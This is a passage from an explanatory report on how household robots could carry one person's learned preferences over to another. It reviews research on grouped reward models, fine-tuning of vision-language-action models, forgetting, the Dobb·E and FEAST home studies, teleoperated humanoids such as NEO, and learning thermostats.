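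The worst-off users gained a good deal from PREC's two special features, the shared encoder and the leak. On one two-legged walker, their average satisfaction rose from 0.19 without these features to 0.48 with them. Although PREC led the comparison, it did not serve everybody well. On the four-legged machine, the worst-off users averaged only 0.17 with the full method, compared with 0.47 for all users.

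### Why separate models did worse

The competing methods that treated each user individually had too little data. One trained a separate reward model for each user, so each model had only 50 or 100 marks to learn from, while PREC learned from a whole group's marks. Another learned an identity vector for each user from the same few marks. The third was an adapted form of variational preference learning, and Kim and colleagues argue that so few marks were not enough to determine its user vectors.

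This last comparison is less decisive than it looks. The adapted encoder took in good and bad marks instead of the comparisons used by the original. It also fixed the common starting distribution in advance, although Poddar and colleagues had found that learning it made their robot experiments more stable. In those experiments, the encoder learned from 5,000 or 10,000 sets of answers. Thirty users give it far fewer examples from which to learn how answers reveal preferences. A company with thousands of customers would be much better placed to use it.

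More data per person also changes the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, PREC was well ahead of separate models when each user gave 10 to 50 marks. With 500 marks each, separate models overtook it on both average satisfaction and the geometric mean. If Ben needs ten seconds to watch and judge a clip, 50 marks take him about eight minutes and 500 take almost an hour and a half. He might agree to that for an artificial leg he walks on every day, but probably not for a robot that puts away glasses.

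For the worst-off users, the single pooled policy was the best or nearly the best when there were few marks, and it fell sharply behind only between 100 and 500 marks. This may be because a pooled policy trained on little data is mediocre for everybody, while a policy for the wrong group can be bad. The pooled policy may therefore be safer at first for someone with unusual preferences.

### Checking a handful of policies

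Kim and colleagues also give a regulatory reason to prefer groups. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, a risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer can do this for five policies, but doing it for a separate policy for each customer is hardly practical. Where the rules are stricter, the manufacturer can choose a smaller *K*.

Household robots don't generally face medical rules, but the argument still partly applies. A company could test five ways of putting away glasses in hundreds of kitchens and find out which of them break things. A policy that takes in a user vector is a single network, but it can behave in more ways than anyone could test. The argument is weaker where the personal component can't do much harm. For example, Ben's choice of which way up his glasses go doesn't need a clinical trial, provided that the robot's movements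 are the same.

A robot can also use more policies for some objects than for others. Li, Wang and colleagues (*When to Personalize Household Object Search*, 2026) simulated residents with different personalities to help a robot guess where people leave their belongings, then asked 200 real people to judge the results. The judges favoured personalised guesses mainly for objects whose place varies. The general guess remained strong for objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same place, so the system personalises its guesses only for objects whose place varies.

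A small set of policies can also help people who share a home. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set that includes a nearly optimal policy for every rule in a family that runs from the plain sum through Nash's product to the worst-off rule. In the earlier table of places for Ana and Ben's glasses, storing them upside down on the low shelf achieves at least 75% of the best possible score under any of these rules. If upright on the low shelf is added as a second option, the better of the two achieves at least about 91%. The couple would still have to choose, but between two arrangements rather than between theories of fairness.

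### People who fit no group

Grouping works only if people fall into groups, which they do for some jobs. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) had 18 real people place screws for a robot to drill. The participants fell into two types, those who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place and those who wanted it to drill each one straight away. From three demonstrations by a new person, the system could identify that person's type with 96.5% accuracy, judged against a human expert's labels. But the task had only three screws, which left little room for people to differ.

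The scripted users in the PREC tests were simpler than people. None of their weights could be negative, so they all liked steady posture and differed only in how much. A policy made for one user was therefore unlikely to do the opposite of what another wanted. No two users in those tests disagreed as completely as Ana and Ben do about their glasses. The users who wanted the bowl in different places did, but their task was much easier. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

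PREC also cannot identify a user who belongs to no group. It gives every user the nearest group's policy, sometimes with high confidence even when the fit is poor. Suppose one group's reward gives each of Ben's 50 marks a probability of 0.52 and every other group's gives each 0.45. Both are close to chance, yet the odds in favour of the first group over any other are about 1,400 to 1. To detect that Ben is a poor fit, the robot would have to check the 0.52 itself, and then ask him more questions instead of treating him as a typical member of the group.

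## Tests of current robot models

Ben could remove most of this guesswork by telling the robot what he wants. Recent robot models accept instructions in ordinary language, so he can include his preference in the request. Researchers have started to test whether the models do as he asks, whether learning a preference makes them worse at other things, and what happens when instructions conflict.

None of these tests measures whether a robot can apply a preference learned from one real person to another. In most of them, researchers or language models invented the users. But the tests cover abilities that a robot would need first, such as dropping one of Ana's habits while keeping the rest of her method.

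### How a preference gets into the model

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. As *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) explains, the finished model has two parts. A vision-language part condenses the images and words into a list of numbers, and an "action head" turns that list into the next few movements.

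The simplest way to personalise such a model is to write the preference next to the task in the prompt. In LIBERO-PeRM, Li and colleagues use prompts of the form "Task: put the mug on the table. Preference: orient the handle outward." The model gets this text at every step, along with new images from two cameras. Ana's and Ben's robots could then run identical networks, and the personal component for each would be a sentence stating that person's preference.

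If the model doesn't act on the sentence, engineers can fine-tune it on recordings that show what the sentence means. Changing every weight in so large a network is often too expensive, as *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) notes, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone, trains two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

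new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, *B* is 2,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 2,000, so together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. A company could keep one shared model and store a small file of these numbers for each customer. Removing Ben's file would restore the original model exactly, but while the file is in use, it can affect everything the robot does for him, including chores he never mentioned.

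### Finishing the task and ignoring the preference

LIBERO-PeRM has 312 simulated tasks, in which a robot arm handles things like mugs, bowls and groceries, and 37 preferences. Eight of the preferences concern motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove. Another 14 concern skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. The other 15 are "user profiles", which affect what the robot picks or where it puts it, such as a liking for red objects or a rule that kitchenware goes in the middle drawer. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences would be in a real home, and the average was 8.35 out of 10. (One of the preferences is for throwing objects instead of placing them.)

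The benchmark gives two scores. Task success is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. For preference satisfaction, each attempt gets 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and a failed task always gets 0.

Li and colleagues first tested six models that had not been trained on preferences. The strongest, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 97.6% of tasks when the prompt included no preference. When the prompt included a motion preference, it completed 97.5% of tasks, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4%. With a skill preference, the completion rate was 100% and the satisfaction score was 25.0%.

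π0.5 probably followed none of the preferences properly, although its satisfaction scores could suggest that it followed about one in four. Both scores are exactly a quarter of the success rate, so the obvious explanation is that every completed task got 1/4, the lowest label above zero. Completing a task did not guarantee that label, since another model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 64% of the skill tasks but scored only 3.2% for satisfaction. But a 1/4 is still far from what the user asked for, and Li and colleagues conclude that π0.5 completed the tasks while ignoring the preferences.

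With user profiles, π0.5 scored 19.1% on both measures. These preferences change which object or place is correct, so a robot that ignores them also fails the task.

If Ben asked this robot to store his glasses the right way up, it would probably put every glass in the cupboard without following the instruction about which way up they should go. Newer models may do better. Physical Intelligence had already described a successor, π0.7, which Li and colleagues did not test.

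### After training on preferences

Li and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune π0.5 on recordings that followed the preferences. Overall satisfaction reached 82.5% in the layouts used for training, but was 28.4% when they tested the same tasks and preferences in new layouts.

| Preference | Satisfaction before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, familiar layout | After fine-tuning, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
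| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

In new layouts, the fine-tuned model scored 26.9% on skill preferences, hardly better than the original model's 25.0% in the table, mainly because it failed to complete tasks. It completed only 28.6% of the skill tasks, though it nearly always did those the preferred way. Before fine-tuning, the model had completed every skill task and ignored how the user wanted it done.

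The same holds less strongly for the three kinds together. In familiar layouts, the average completed task earned 0.97 out of 1 for satisfaction, and in new layouts it earned 0.76. Success fell much further, from 85.0% to 37.5%. So if Ben's kitchen counts as a new layout, the main danger is that the robot won't manage the chore at all. (The tasks it completed may also have been the easy ones, in which case 0.76 is too flattering.)

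Training on about 2,250 recordings worked better when they were spread over five layouts than when they were concentrated in two. Adding recordings of the same tasks in the same layouts without any preference also helped. Comparing recordings of the same chore in the same room, with and without Ana's habit, shows which part is the habit. Performance remained limited when both the layout and the task changed.

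The benchmark has more than 100 recordings per task on average, which a planning program generated from one human demonstration of each skill. No user could supply that much data by hand. Li and colleagues estimate that someone can add a preference for about five tasks in 20 minutes, but in a simulator that already contains the rooms and objects. Ben would first need a simulated copy of his kitchen.

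### Removing one preference from a pair

Suppose some of Ana's recordings show her moving glasses slowly, and others show her moving them slowly and placing them upside down. Ben wants his glasses upside down but is happy for the robot to move at full speed. In principle, the robot only needs to subtract "slowly" from "slowly and upside down".

Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked it to follow the second alone. The model completed 37.5% of the tasks but did not satisfy the requested preference in any of them.

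The model did better in the opposite direction, managing two preferences together in 25% of attempts after learning them separately. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the number of attempts may have been small, but 0% is still a bad result for reusing part of what Ana taught. The model had apparently learned the combination as a single way of doing the task. The recordings in principle contained enough information to separate the two preferences, so the obstacle here was the learning method.

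### What happens to the other chores

Teaching the robot Ana's way could also make it worse at the chore itself. Li and colleagues compared three ways of training π0.5 with LoRA. The first used only recordings with preferences, the second used the general LIBERO tasks and then the preference recordings, and the third mixed the two sets of data.

| Training data | Success with no stated preference | Satisfaction: motion | Satisfaction: skill | Satisfaction: user profile |
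|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Not reported | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% |
| General tasks, then preferences | 52.3% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| Both mixed together | 91.0% | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

When training on preferences came last, the robot failed nearly half of the tasks for which nobody had stated a preference. Mixing the preference data with the other training data prevented most of that damage and gave the best results for skills and user profiles. It also helped when the prompt only implied the preference, for example by mentioning that a mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch. Satisfaction on these prompts was 70.1% with mixed data and 42.6% with preference data only.

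Mixing weakened motion preferences, but training in sequence weakened them about as much, so the cause may be the general data rather than the mixing. Li and colleagues trained each version once and tested it ten times, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller differences.

The loss of ordinary skills is a familiar problem in neural networks, known as catastrophic forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* measured it by teaching models tasks one after another. When the tasks involved different objects, the success rate of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, fell by an average of about 70 percentage points on earlier tasks. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks reduced the drop only to 61 points.

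Replaying old data worked far better. When the researchers kept about 20% of the data from each earlier task and mixed it into the training for the next one, performance on the earlier tasks no longer dropped. With 2%, models like π0 lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while smaller models without any earlier training lost 40 to 50. Even after heavy forgetting, π0 regained its best performance on an old task within 6% to 10.5% of the original number of training steps, so most of the skill was evidently still in the network. But the retraining used all the original recordings of the task, which the manufacturer probably has and Ben doesn't.

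Replay may not preserve all of a model's earlier abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model only on robot data cut its score from 88.9% to 0.04% on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Guessing would score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general picture questions did not prevent the decline. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a more successful approach, which mixes in general data and also stops the training of the action head from altering the vision-language part.

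Other researchers report that LoRA largely avoids the problem. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes robot movements in words, so that they resemble what the network already knows, and then trains it with LoRA alone. In over 800 experiments with real robots, the model kept its general abilities and could follow instructions in several languages. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that LoRA preserves more than full fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and ordinary success still fell to 52.3% when the preferences came last, so LoRA evidently doesn't protect the robot's other skills by itself.

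*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) combines the weights of the original model with those of the fine-tuned one. The merged model kept its general abilities and performed better than either of the two on unfamiliar versions of the new task.

If the company trains the shared model on Ana's lessons, Ben's robot may get worse at chores that neither Ana nor Ben ever discussed. If the company instead stores the lessons in a LoRA file that only Ana's robot loads, only her robot can lose skill.

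### Leaving the weights alone

A robot can follow some preferences without further training. Lee, Mo and Han (2026) studied requests for personal belongings in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*. A standard model treats "my cup" as "a cup" and picks up any cup in view. Their system changes the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged.

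Ben takes about five photos of his cup. When he asks for it, an object detector finds every cup in view. The system matches each photo to the cup it most resembles and picks the cup with the most matches. It tints that cup red in the camera image, tracks it from frame to frame, and changes "my cup" to "the red cup" in the instruction. The robot model can already pick up a red cup. When either the tint or the new wording was left out, the model chose among similar cups more or less at random.

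In simulation and on a real robot arm, this method beat the unmodified models and methods that train a new "word" for the object. It carries no risk of forgetting, and one robot can store photos of both Ana's cup and Ben's, as long as it knows who is speaking. But the method only tells the robot which object someone means, so Ben can't use it to ask for his glasses to be placed the right way up.

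### Working out a preference from a few recordings

People don't always say what they want, so Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, tested whether models could infer a preference from about three recordings of a simulated user and then apply it in a different setting. Their Preference-based Planning benchmark has 290 preferences and 50 simulated scenes. The preferences cover details, such as filling a cup halfway; where things go, such as fruit in the fridge; and the order of steps, such as washing before cooking.

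GPT-4V, which was given the recordings as video from the user's point of view, identified the right preference 43% of the time. GPT-4, which was given the same actions as a written list, did so 77% of the time, so much of the difficulty was in understanding the video. Video models were also more sensitive to a change of scene. For preferences about where things go, GPT-4V scored 53% when the recordings and the test shared a room and objects and 48% when they differed, while GPT-4 scored 86% in both cases. A model that learns from video may associate Ana's habit of putting fruit in the fridge with her particular kitchen, even though the habit doesn't depend on what the fridge looks like.

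Xu and colleagues also compared the models' plans with the correct ones by counting how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace. For preferences about where things go, a correct plan had 15.8 actions on average:

| What GPT-4 did | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|
| Planned directly from the recordings | 12.2 |
| Named the preference first, then planned | 2.2 |
| Received the correct preference, then planned | 0.1 |

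TidyBot's language model also sorted laundry better when it wrote a rule first. Preferences about order were harder. Correct plans averaged 35.9 actions, and GPT-4 still needed 12.3 corrections when it was given the correct preference. These models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at interpreting video. Current models also often reason in words before they answer, so asking them to name the preference first may help less now.

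A preference written in words is also easier to remove than one stored in a network's weights. If the robot has noted that Ana likes to move slowly and that she stores glasses upside down, it can delete the first note when it works for Ben. The fine-tuned π0.5 failed at this kind of separation. However, the robot still needs a model that can act on the remaining note, and Xu and colleagues tested plans rather than arm movements.

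### Contradictory instructions

If Ana and Ben share the robot, its prompt may contain both of their preferences. Li and colleagues tested π0.5 with pairs of preferences that it couldn't satisfy together, and scored it on whichever one it followed better. Even so, preference satisfaction was 47.8%, compared with 63.4% without the conflict, and task success fell from 73% to 66%. The model didn't consistently follow either preference better than the other.

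When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts and followed the preference in 29.2%. In the other 37.5%, it did neither. A person would probably have asked what to do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot asks.

The rules for settling conflicts between people, such as adding up their satisfaction or protecting the worse-off person, all work only if the robot can carry out what they select. A model that receives both people's wishes may stop halfway, with the glass still in its gripper. These results suggest that something other than the model should apply the rule first and give the model a single instruction.

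### The values a model starts with

A robot may also have preferences that none of its users taught it. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examined these with 8,707 synthetic household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's job and several possible actions. In one scene, a woman is crouching against a hallway wall, crying, and the floor is wet. The robot can mop up the water, which puts safety first, or try to comfort her.

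Researchers tested ten vision-language models used to plan a robot's next action. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave low priority to privacy and protecting sensitive information. These defaults are a poor match for someone who cares more about privacy than about an efficiently tidied desk.

A user could tell a robot to put a value such as privacy first. The tested models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when their usual choice already served the named value, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the instruction named a different one.

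In the conflicting cases, the models did no better than random choice, which would have succeeded about 20% of the time because several actions in a scene can serve the same value. The instruction did change some decisions, since the models' usual choice was wrong in all of these cases by definition. Misunderstanding explains only part of the poor performance. Even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it succeeded in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases.

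Han and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smallest models with LoRA, at rank 16, to choose actions according to a stated value. In the conflicting cases, its success rose from 18% to 78% on scenes that were not in its training data. The training teaches the robot to follow whichever value a person names, not one particular person's values, so a company could do it once for all users. On a separate test with written answers instead of household scenes, the improvement was much smaller, from 48% to 53.5%.

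The ten models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might follow such instructions better without extra training. Language models also wrote the scenes and people's reactions, and labeled each action with the value it served. Nobody who lives with a robot helped decide which answers were correct.

### When a second person interrupts

Conflicts in a shared kitchen often begin while the robot is working for someone. *COMMET* covers four kinds of interruption: an object is missing, an obstacle such as a closed door blocks the next step, another person is in the way, or another person talks to the robot. If Ben speaks to the robot while it is working for Ana, it can ignore him, pause to talk, switch to his task, or tell Ana and wait for her instructions.

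In *COMMET*, the robot first has to notice the interruption. It compares what it hears and sees with stored examples, which takes a fraction of a second, and uses a fine-tuned vision-language model if it finds no close match. The system was right in 87.3% of 224 test cases, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o. It got 23% of the real conflicts wrong, while GPT-4o missed or misjudged half of them. The stored examples saved only about 0.2 seconds per decision and did not make the system more accurate than the fine-tuned model alone.

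The system draws on 20 example situations when it responds, five for each kind of interruption. The user selects a response to each situation in advance and marks how urgent it is. The researchers built a screen where people could rate the system's predictions of what they would want, but they don't report how accurate those predictions were.

If Ana sets up the robot and always chooses "ignore and keep original steps", the robot will correctly follow her preferences by ignoring Ben when he asks it to leave his glasses alone.

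## Observations of robots and learning devices in real homes

The most direct test would be to have one person teach a robot in their own kitchen, move the robot to another person's kitchen, and ask the second person a month later what they had to change. The closest home studies did only parts of this. In one, researchers taught a robot chores in ten homes but didn't score whether it did them the way the residents liked. In another, researchers recorded what two people wanted from a feeding robot but never tried one person's settings on the other. Even that is unusual, because researchers typically test feeding robots one component at a time in a laboratory, as Nanavati (2025) points out in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*.

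### Five minutes of teaching in a new home

In *On Bringing Robots Home*, Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested Dobb·E, a system for teaching chores to a one-armed robot on wheels. A person demonstrates a chore with the Stick, a $25 reacher-grabber with an iPhone mounted on it. The robot carries an iPhone in the same position, so a recording made with the Stick looks much like what the robot will see.

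Volunteers in 22 New York homes first recorded 5,620 demonstrations, 13 hours in all, of tasks like opening drawers and picking up objects. The shared skill is an encoder that condenses each camera image into 512 numbers. The researchers trained it only on the images from these demonstrations, without the movements, so it could learn what a drawer handle looks like but not how gently the volunteers pulled it.

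The rest of the training was specific to one task in one new home. Someone spent five minutes giving about 24 demonstrations of the task. The system then adjusted the encoder and trained a small network on top of it to turn each image and its depth readings into the robot's next movement. About 25 minutes later, the robot had a policy for the task. Each task had its own copy of the network, so learning a new task couldn't make the robot worse at an old one, as can happen when a single model for every chore is fine-tuned.

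The team tested the robot on 109 tasks in 10 homes that had not supplied any of the earlier recordings, with ten attempts at each task. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts overall, and at least half the time on 102 of the tasks. The encoder trained on the strangers' recordings raised success by at least 23% compared with encoders trained on much larger collections of internet data.

The ability to see a home carried over from one household to another, but the local policy learned the task goal, the demonstrator's habits and the circumstances of the day together. In one home, the robot failed all ten attempts to open an air fryer. The shiny handle gave bad depth readings, and it had reflected the demonstrator during the lesson but the robot afterwards. In the same home, the robot couldn't put an object on a shelf that looked just like the one it came from. When the researchers gave it a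 red book to aim for, it succeeded seven times out of ten.

None of this measures whether the robot satisfied anyone's preferences. The researchers apparently gave most of the demonstrations themselves, so the robot may not have learned any resident's way of doing things. Many of the tasks, such as closing a drawer, also left little room for preferences. The group of tasks most like putting away glasses, which involved picking up, turning and placing objects, had the lowest success rate, at 56%.

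Having Ben teach the robot from scratch is less wasteful, though, if each lesson takes only five minutes. Forty chores would take him a little over three hours. However, the average demonstration lasted less than four seconds, and emptying a rack of glasses takes much longer.

He would also need some practice teaching the robot. In the laboratory, two novices each taught it the same two tasks, in opposite orders. After their first lessons, the robot succeeded in 10% of attempts for one novice and none for the other, compared with 100% and 70% after the researchers' own demonstrations of those tasks. After the novices' second lessons, it succeeded in 70% and 90% of attempts, close to the researchers' results on the same tasks.

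If Ana and Ben shared a kitchen and gave 12 demonstrations each, Dobb·E could average the two sets, because it trains its policies by minimising squared error. This is how the glass ended up on its side in the earlier example.

### Two people and a feeding robot

In *FEAST*, a study of a feeding robot, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 21 people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury, who together made 46 types of request. People who raised the same subject often wanted different things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to their head, while another had a tracheostomy and had to eat slowly. One would have liked the robot to choose each bite when there was company, while another felt that waiting for a machine after pressing a switch took away their control.

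The robot can give its user food or a drink and hold a cloth for wiping the mouth. Each of these skills has named settings. For picking up a bite, they include

- speed: low, medium or high
- waiting time before continuing: 5 to 100 seconds
- asking for confirmation: yes or no

The user types or says what should change, and a language model (GPT-4o) converts the request into new settings. A separate program rejects any setting outside the permitted range. The language model can also add steps, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat to a resting position. The system then describes the changes to the user in plain words.

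This separates the shared skill from the personal component more cleanly than most of the learning methods do. The robot spears a piece of chicken the same way for everybody, while the personal component is a list that the user can ask about and correct. The language model made mistakes. When one user asked to confirm the end of a sip with a button, it also applied the change to the fork and the cloth. The user found out by asking the robot, and got the settings right after several attempts.

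In January 2025, two people used the robot at home over five days. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury that leaves very little movement in the head and neck. Each ate three meals, one alone, one in front of the television and one with company. Their needs differed a good deal:

| | Whitneck | Howe |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a bite | Leans forward to a metal fork | Needs the robot to put a silicone fork inside the mouth |
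| Signal for the next bite or sip in company | The standard open mouth | A new gesture, holding the mouth open for longer |
| Robot's position in company | Moves back after every bite | Rarely felt in the way |

Some of these differences came from the seating. Whitneck's companion sat on the far side of the robot, which blocked the view, while Howe's sat directly across the table. Others came from how Whitneck and Howe moved. Talking would have triggered the standard gesture for Howe, but Whitneck could chat without triggering it, which took a wide-open mouth. Whitneck also asked the robot to feed "as fast as you can" and to dip strawberries deeper into the cream, and Howe told it to be quiet.

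The fork's final position can be a preference for one person and a requirement for another. Someone who can lean forward might reasonably prefer either way of taking a bite, but a robot that stops in front of Howe's mouth has failed to deliver the food. A robot that had learned only from Whitneck would have no basis for treating the final position as a requirement. The same problem can arise in an ordinary kitchen if Ana likes things kept on a high shelf that Ben can't reach.

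Jenamani and colleagues transferred settings only between meals eaten by the same person. After each participant had adjusted the robot for the meal they ate alone, the researchers used those settings as the starting point for the other two meals, and the participants changed them further. Nobody started Howe with Whitneck's settings, so the study doesn't show how many corrections that would have prevented or caused. Whitneck suggested letting people describe where they are eating and get a suitable set of settings to refine. Other users' settings might be a good source for these.

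One setting per skill was sometimes not enough, even for one person. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but the robot had a single value for how deep to dip, so that value needed adjusting between bites. Interviewees also expected their wishes to change with their energy during the day and as their illness progressed.

The feeding robot picked up about 89% of bites and delivered about 93% successfully, though the researchers had to step in 18 times over the six meals. Both participants said it gave them more control than their human caregivers did, but they were also co-authors who had helped design the system since 2022, so it is unsurprising that it had the settings they needed. An occupational therapist who was new to the system invented ten scenarios and preferred the personalised robot in all of them. This is encouraging, but the users in those scenarios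 were imagined. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) still lists customisation across diverse users and settings as an open challenge.

### Robots on sale and on trial in 2026

The best-documented household robot on sale is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. Early buyers pay $20,000. The Robot Report listed opening doors, fetching things and turning off lights among the jobs NEO would do from the first day. If NEO hasn't been trained to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to do it by controlling the robot remotely, which also provides training data.

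When NEO launched in October 2025, human operators did all the work in at least one reporter's trial, which DroneXL (2025) summarised. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian report on NEO, still described it as working under an operator with a virtual-reality headset. According to Notebookcheck, 1X has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch. Contrary Research reports that the first deliveries to consumers have begun, but it is hard to establish how many homes have a NEO.

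Companies have also started to offer home cleaning by humanoid robots. Tau Robotics charges selected customers in San Francisco $30 an hour and usually sends two robots, as Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. It is unclear what Tau stores about a household between visits, or whether it trains a shared model on what the robots record.

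Robot makers' videos are a poor guide to how much a robot does on its own. In *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner checked ten popular videos, some of which weren't about homes. Three came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, and five had no label. Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, which was from 1X.

1X is more open about what NEO sends back. In answers to customers' questions, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it uses data from homes to train the robot's general model, doesn't build a profile of the user, and lets owners opt out. But according to The Jerusalem Post, its chief executive, Bernt Øyvind Børnich, expected that buyers would have to let operators see into their homes and let 1X collect training data. The company may have changed its policy, or the opt-out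 may cover only some of the data. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, Børnich predicted that robots would eventually supply almost all of the training data, and the internet only a small part.

What NEO remembers about one household is much less clear. Owners can mark rooms as off limits and have people's faces blurred, but these privacy settings contain no information about how Ana likes her glasses. If "no profile" is meant literally, 1X keeps no list of her preferences, and her habits could affect NEO only through the model that every customer uses. More likely, the phrase refers to advertising or similar profiles, and the robot may well store preferences locally.

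It is equally unclear whether NEO can tell Ana from Ben. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the person who places the order and accepts the privacy policy. This is normal for a sales contract and doesn't show how the robot treats anyone else. But if Ana ordered the robot, Ben will appear in the recordings without having agreed to the terms.

Most humanoids probably learn little from the people they live with. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) explain that developers typically train a policy in advance and then freeze it, and that most robots discard much of their experience. When researchers let robots change after delivery, they increasingly use small removable modules, like the LoRA files that could hold one customer's habits. But the survey mainly covers how robots adapt to changes in their tasks, surroundings and bodies.

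### The operator's habits

Remote operation involves a third person, the operator, whose habits can also affect how a task is done. When an operator puts away Ben's glasses, the recording shows what Ben asked for and how the operator handles anything Ben didn't specify. If the operator stores glasses upside down at home, Ben's may end up that way too. A robot trained on such recordings could then repeat the habit for people who have never had contact with the operator or Ana. A few hundred operators working in thousands of homes would have a large influence on how robots do chores, as small groups of paid raters did on early chatbots.

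Operators could also make it easier to tell their own habits from a household's, if the company keeps good records. If the glasses stand upside down in every home where one operator works, but the right way up in the same homes when a colleague takes over, the habit is the operator's. If they stand upside down in Ana's kitchen whoever is operating, while both operators store them upright elsewhere, the habit is probably hers or her household's. This comparison isn't possible when each person gives demonstrations only in their own home.

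Privacy protection can interfere with that comparison. The lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that a company like 1X may collect anything from where people keep their dish soap to live video of their children, and that such data need strong safeguards, including anonymisation. But if the company removes every link between a recording and a household, it can no longer make the comparison. Replacing names with permanent code numbers would preserve the link but make it easier to identify people again. 1X does not appear to have explained which of these it does.

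### Thermostats and shared smart homes

People have lived with learning thermostats for much longer than with humanoids. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, builds a heating schedule from the times when people turn its dial. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people who had lived with one, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. They liked it overall, but found its learning less useful and harder to understand than they had expected. One reason was that the thermostat couldn't detect why somebody had changed the temperature. Some participants found ways to work around its mistakes.

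This is the same problem as with Ana's full right shelf, but in a commercial product. If Ana turns up the heating at eleven one night because she is ill, the thermostat may start warming the house at eleven every night. Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a change as an exception so that the device wouldn't learn from it. Ana could likewise tell a robot that the left shelf is just for today.

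In a shared home, a thermostat that learns only from its dial pools everyone's adjustments, because the dial doesn't identify who turned it. Following the latest instruction is reasonable for the next ten minutes, but a device that also learns from that instruction applies it the next week too.

*Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examined homes where several people lived with connected devices. The researchers interviewed 18 participants and sent them short questionnaires during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role, often choosing, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children negotiated over using the devices. Other members of the household raised few privacy concerns, but most participants had brought the devices into the home themselves, so the study gathered little from the people who might have complained.

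That is also a reason to be careful with the main finding, since enthusiasts may overestimate how much control they have. The samples were small, and early buyers of smart devices aren't typical of the people who may one day own a robot. The devices also differ from robots. A room can have only one temperature at a time, whereas a robot can treat Ana's and Ben's glasses differently. On the other hand, Ben can correct a thermostat by turning the dial, but he may have to give a robot another lesson.

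Ben can at least talk to a robot in his kitchen without installing anything first. How much this helps depends on whose instructions the robot accepts. The Jerusalem Post reports that NEO's owner will use an app to choose its tasks and decide when an operator may take control. If only Ana has the app, Ben may have to ask her to have the robot turn his glasses the right way up.
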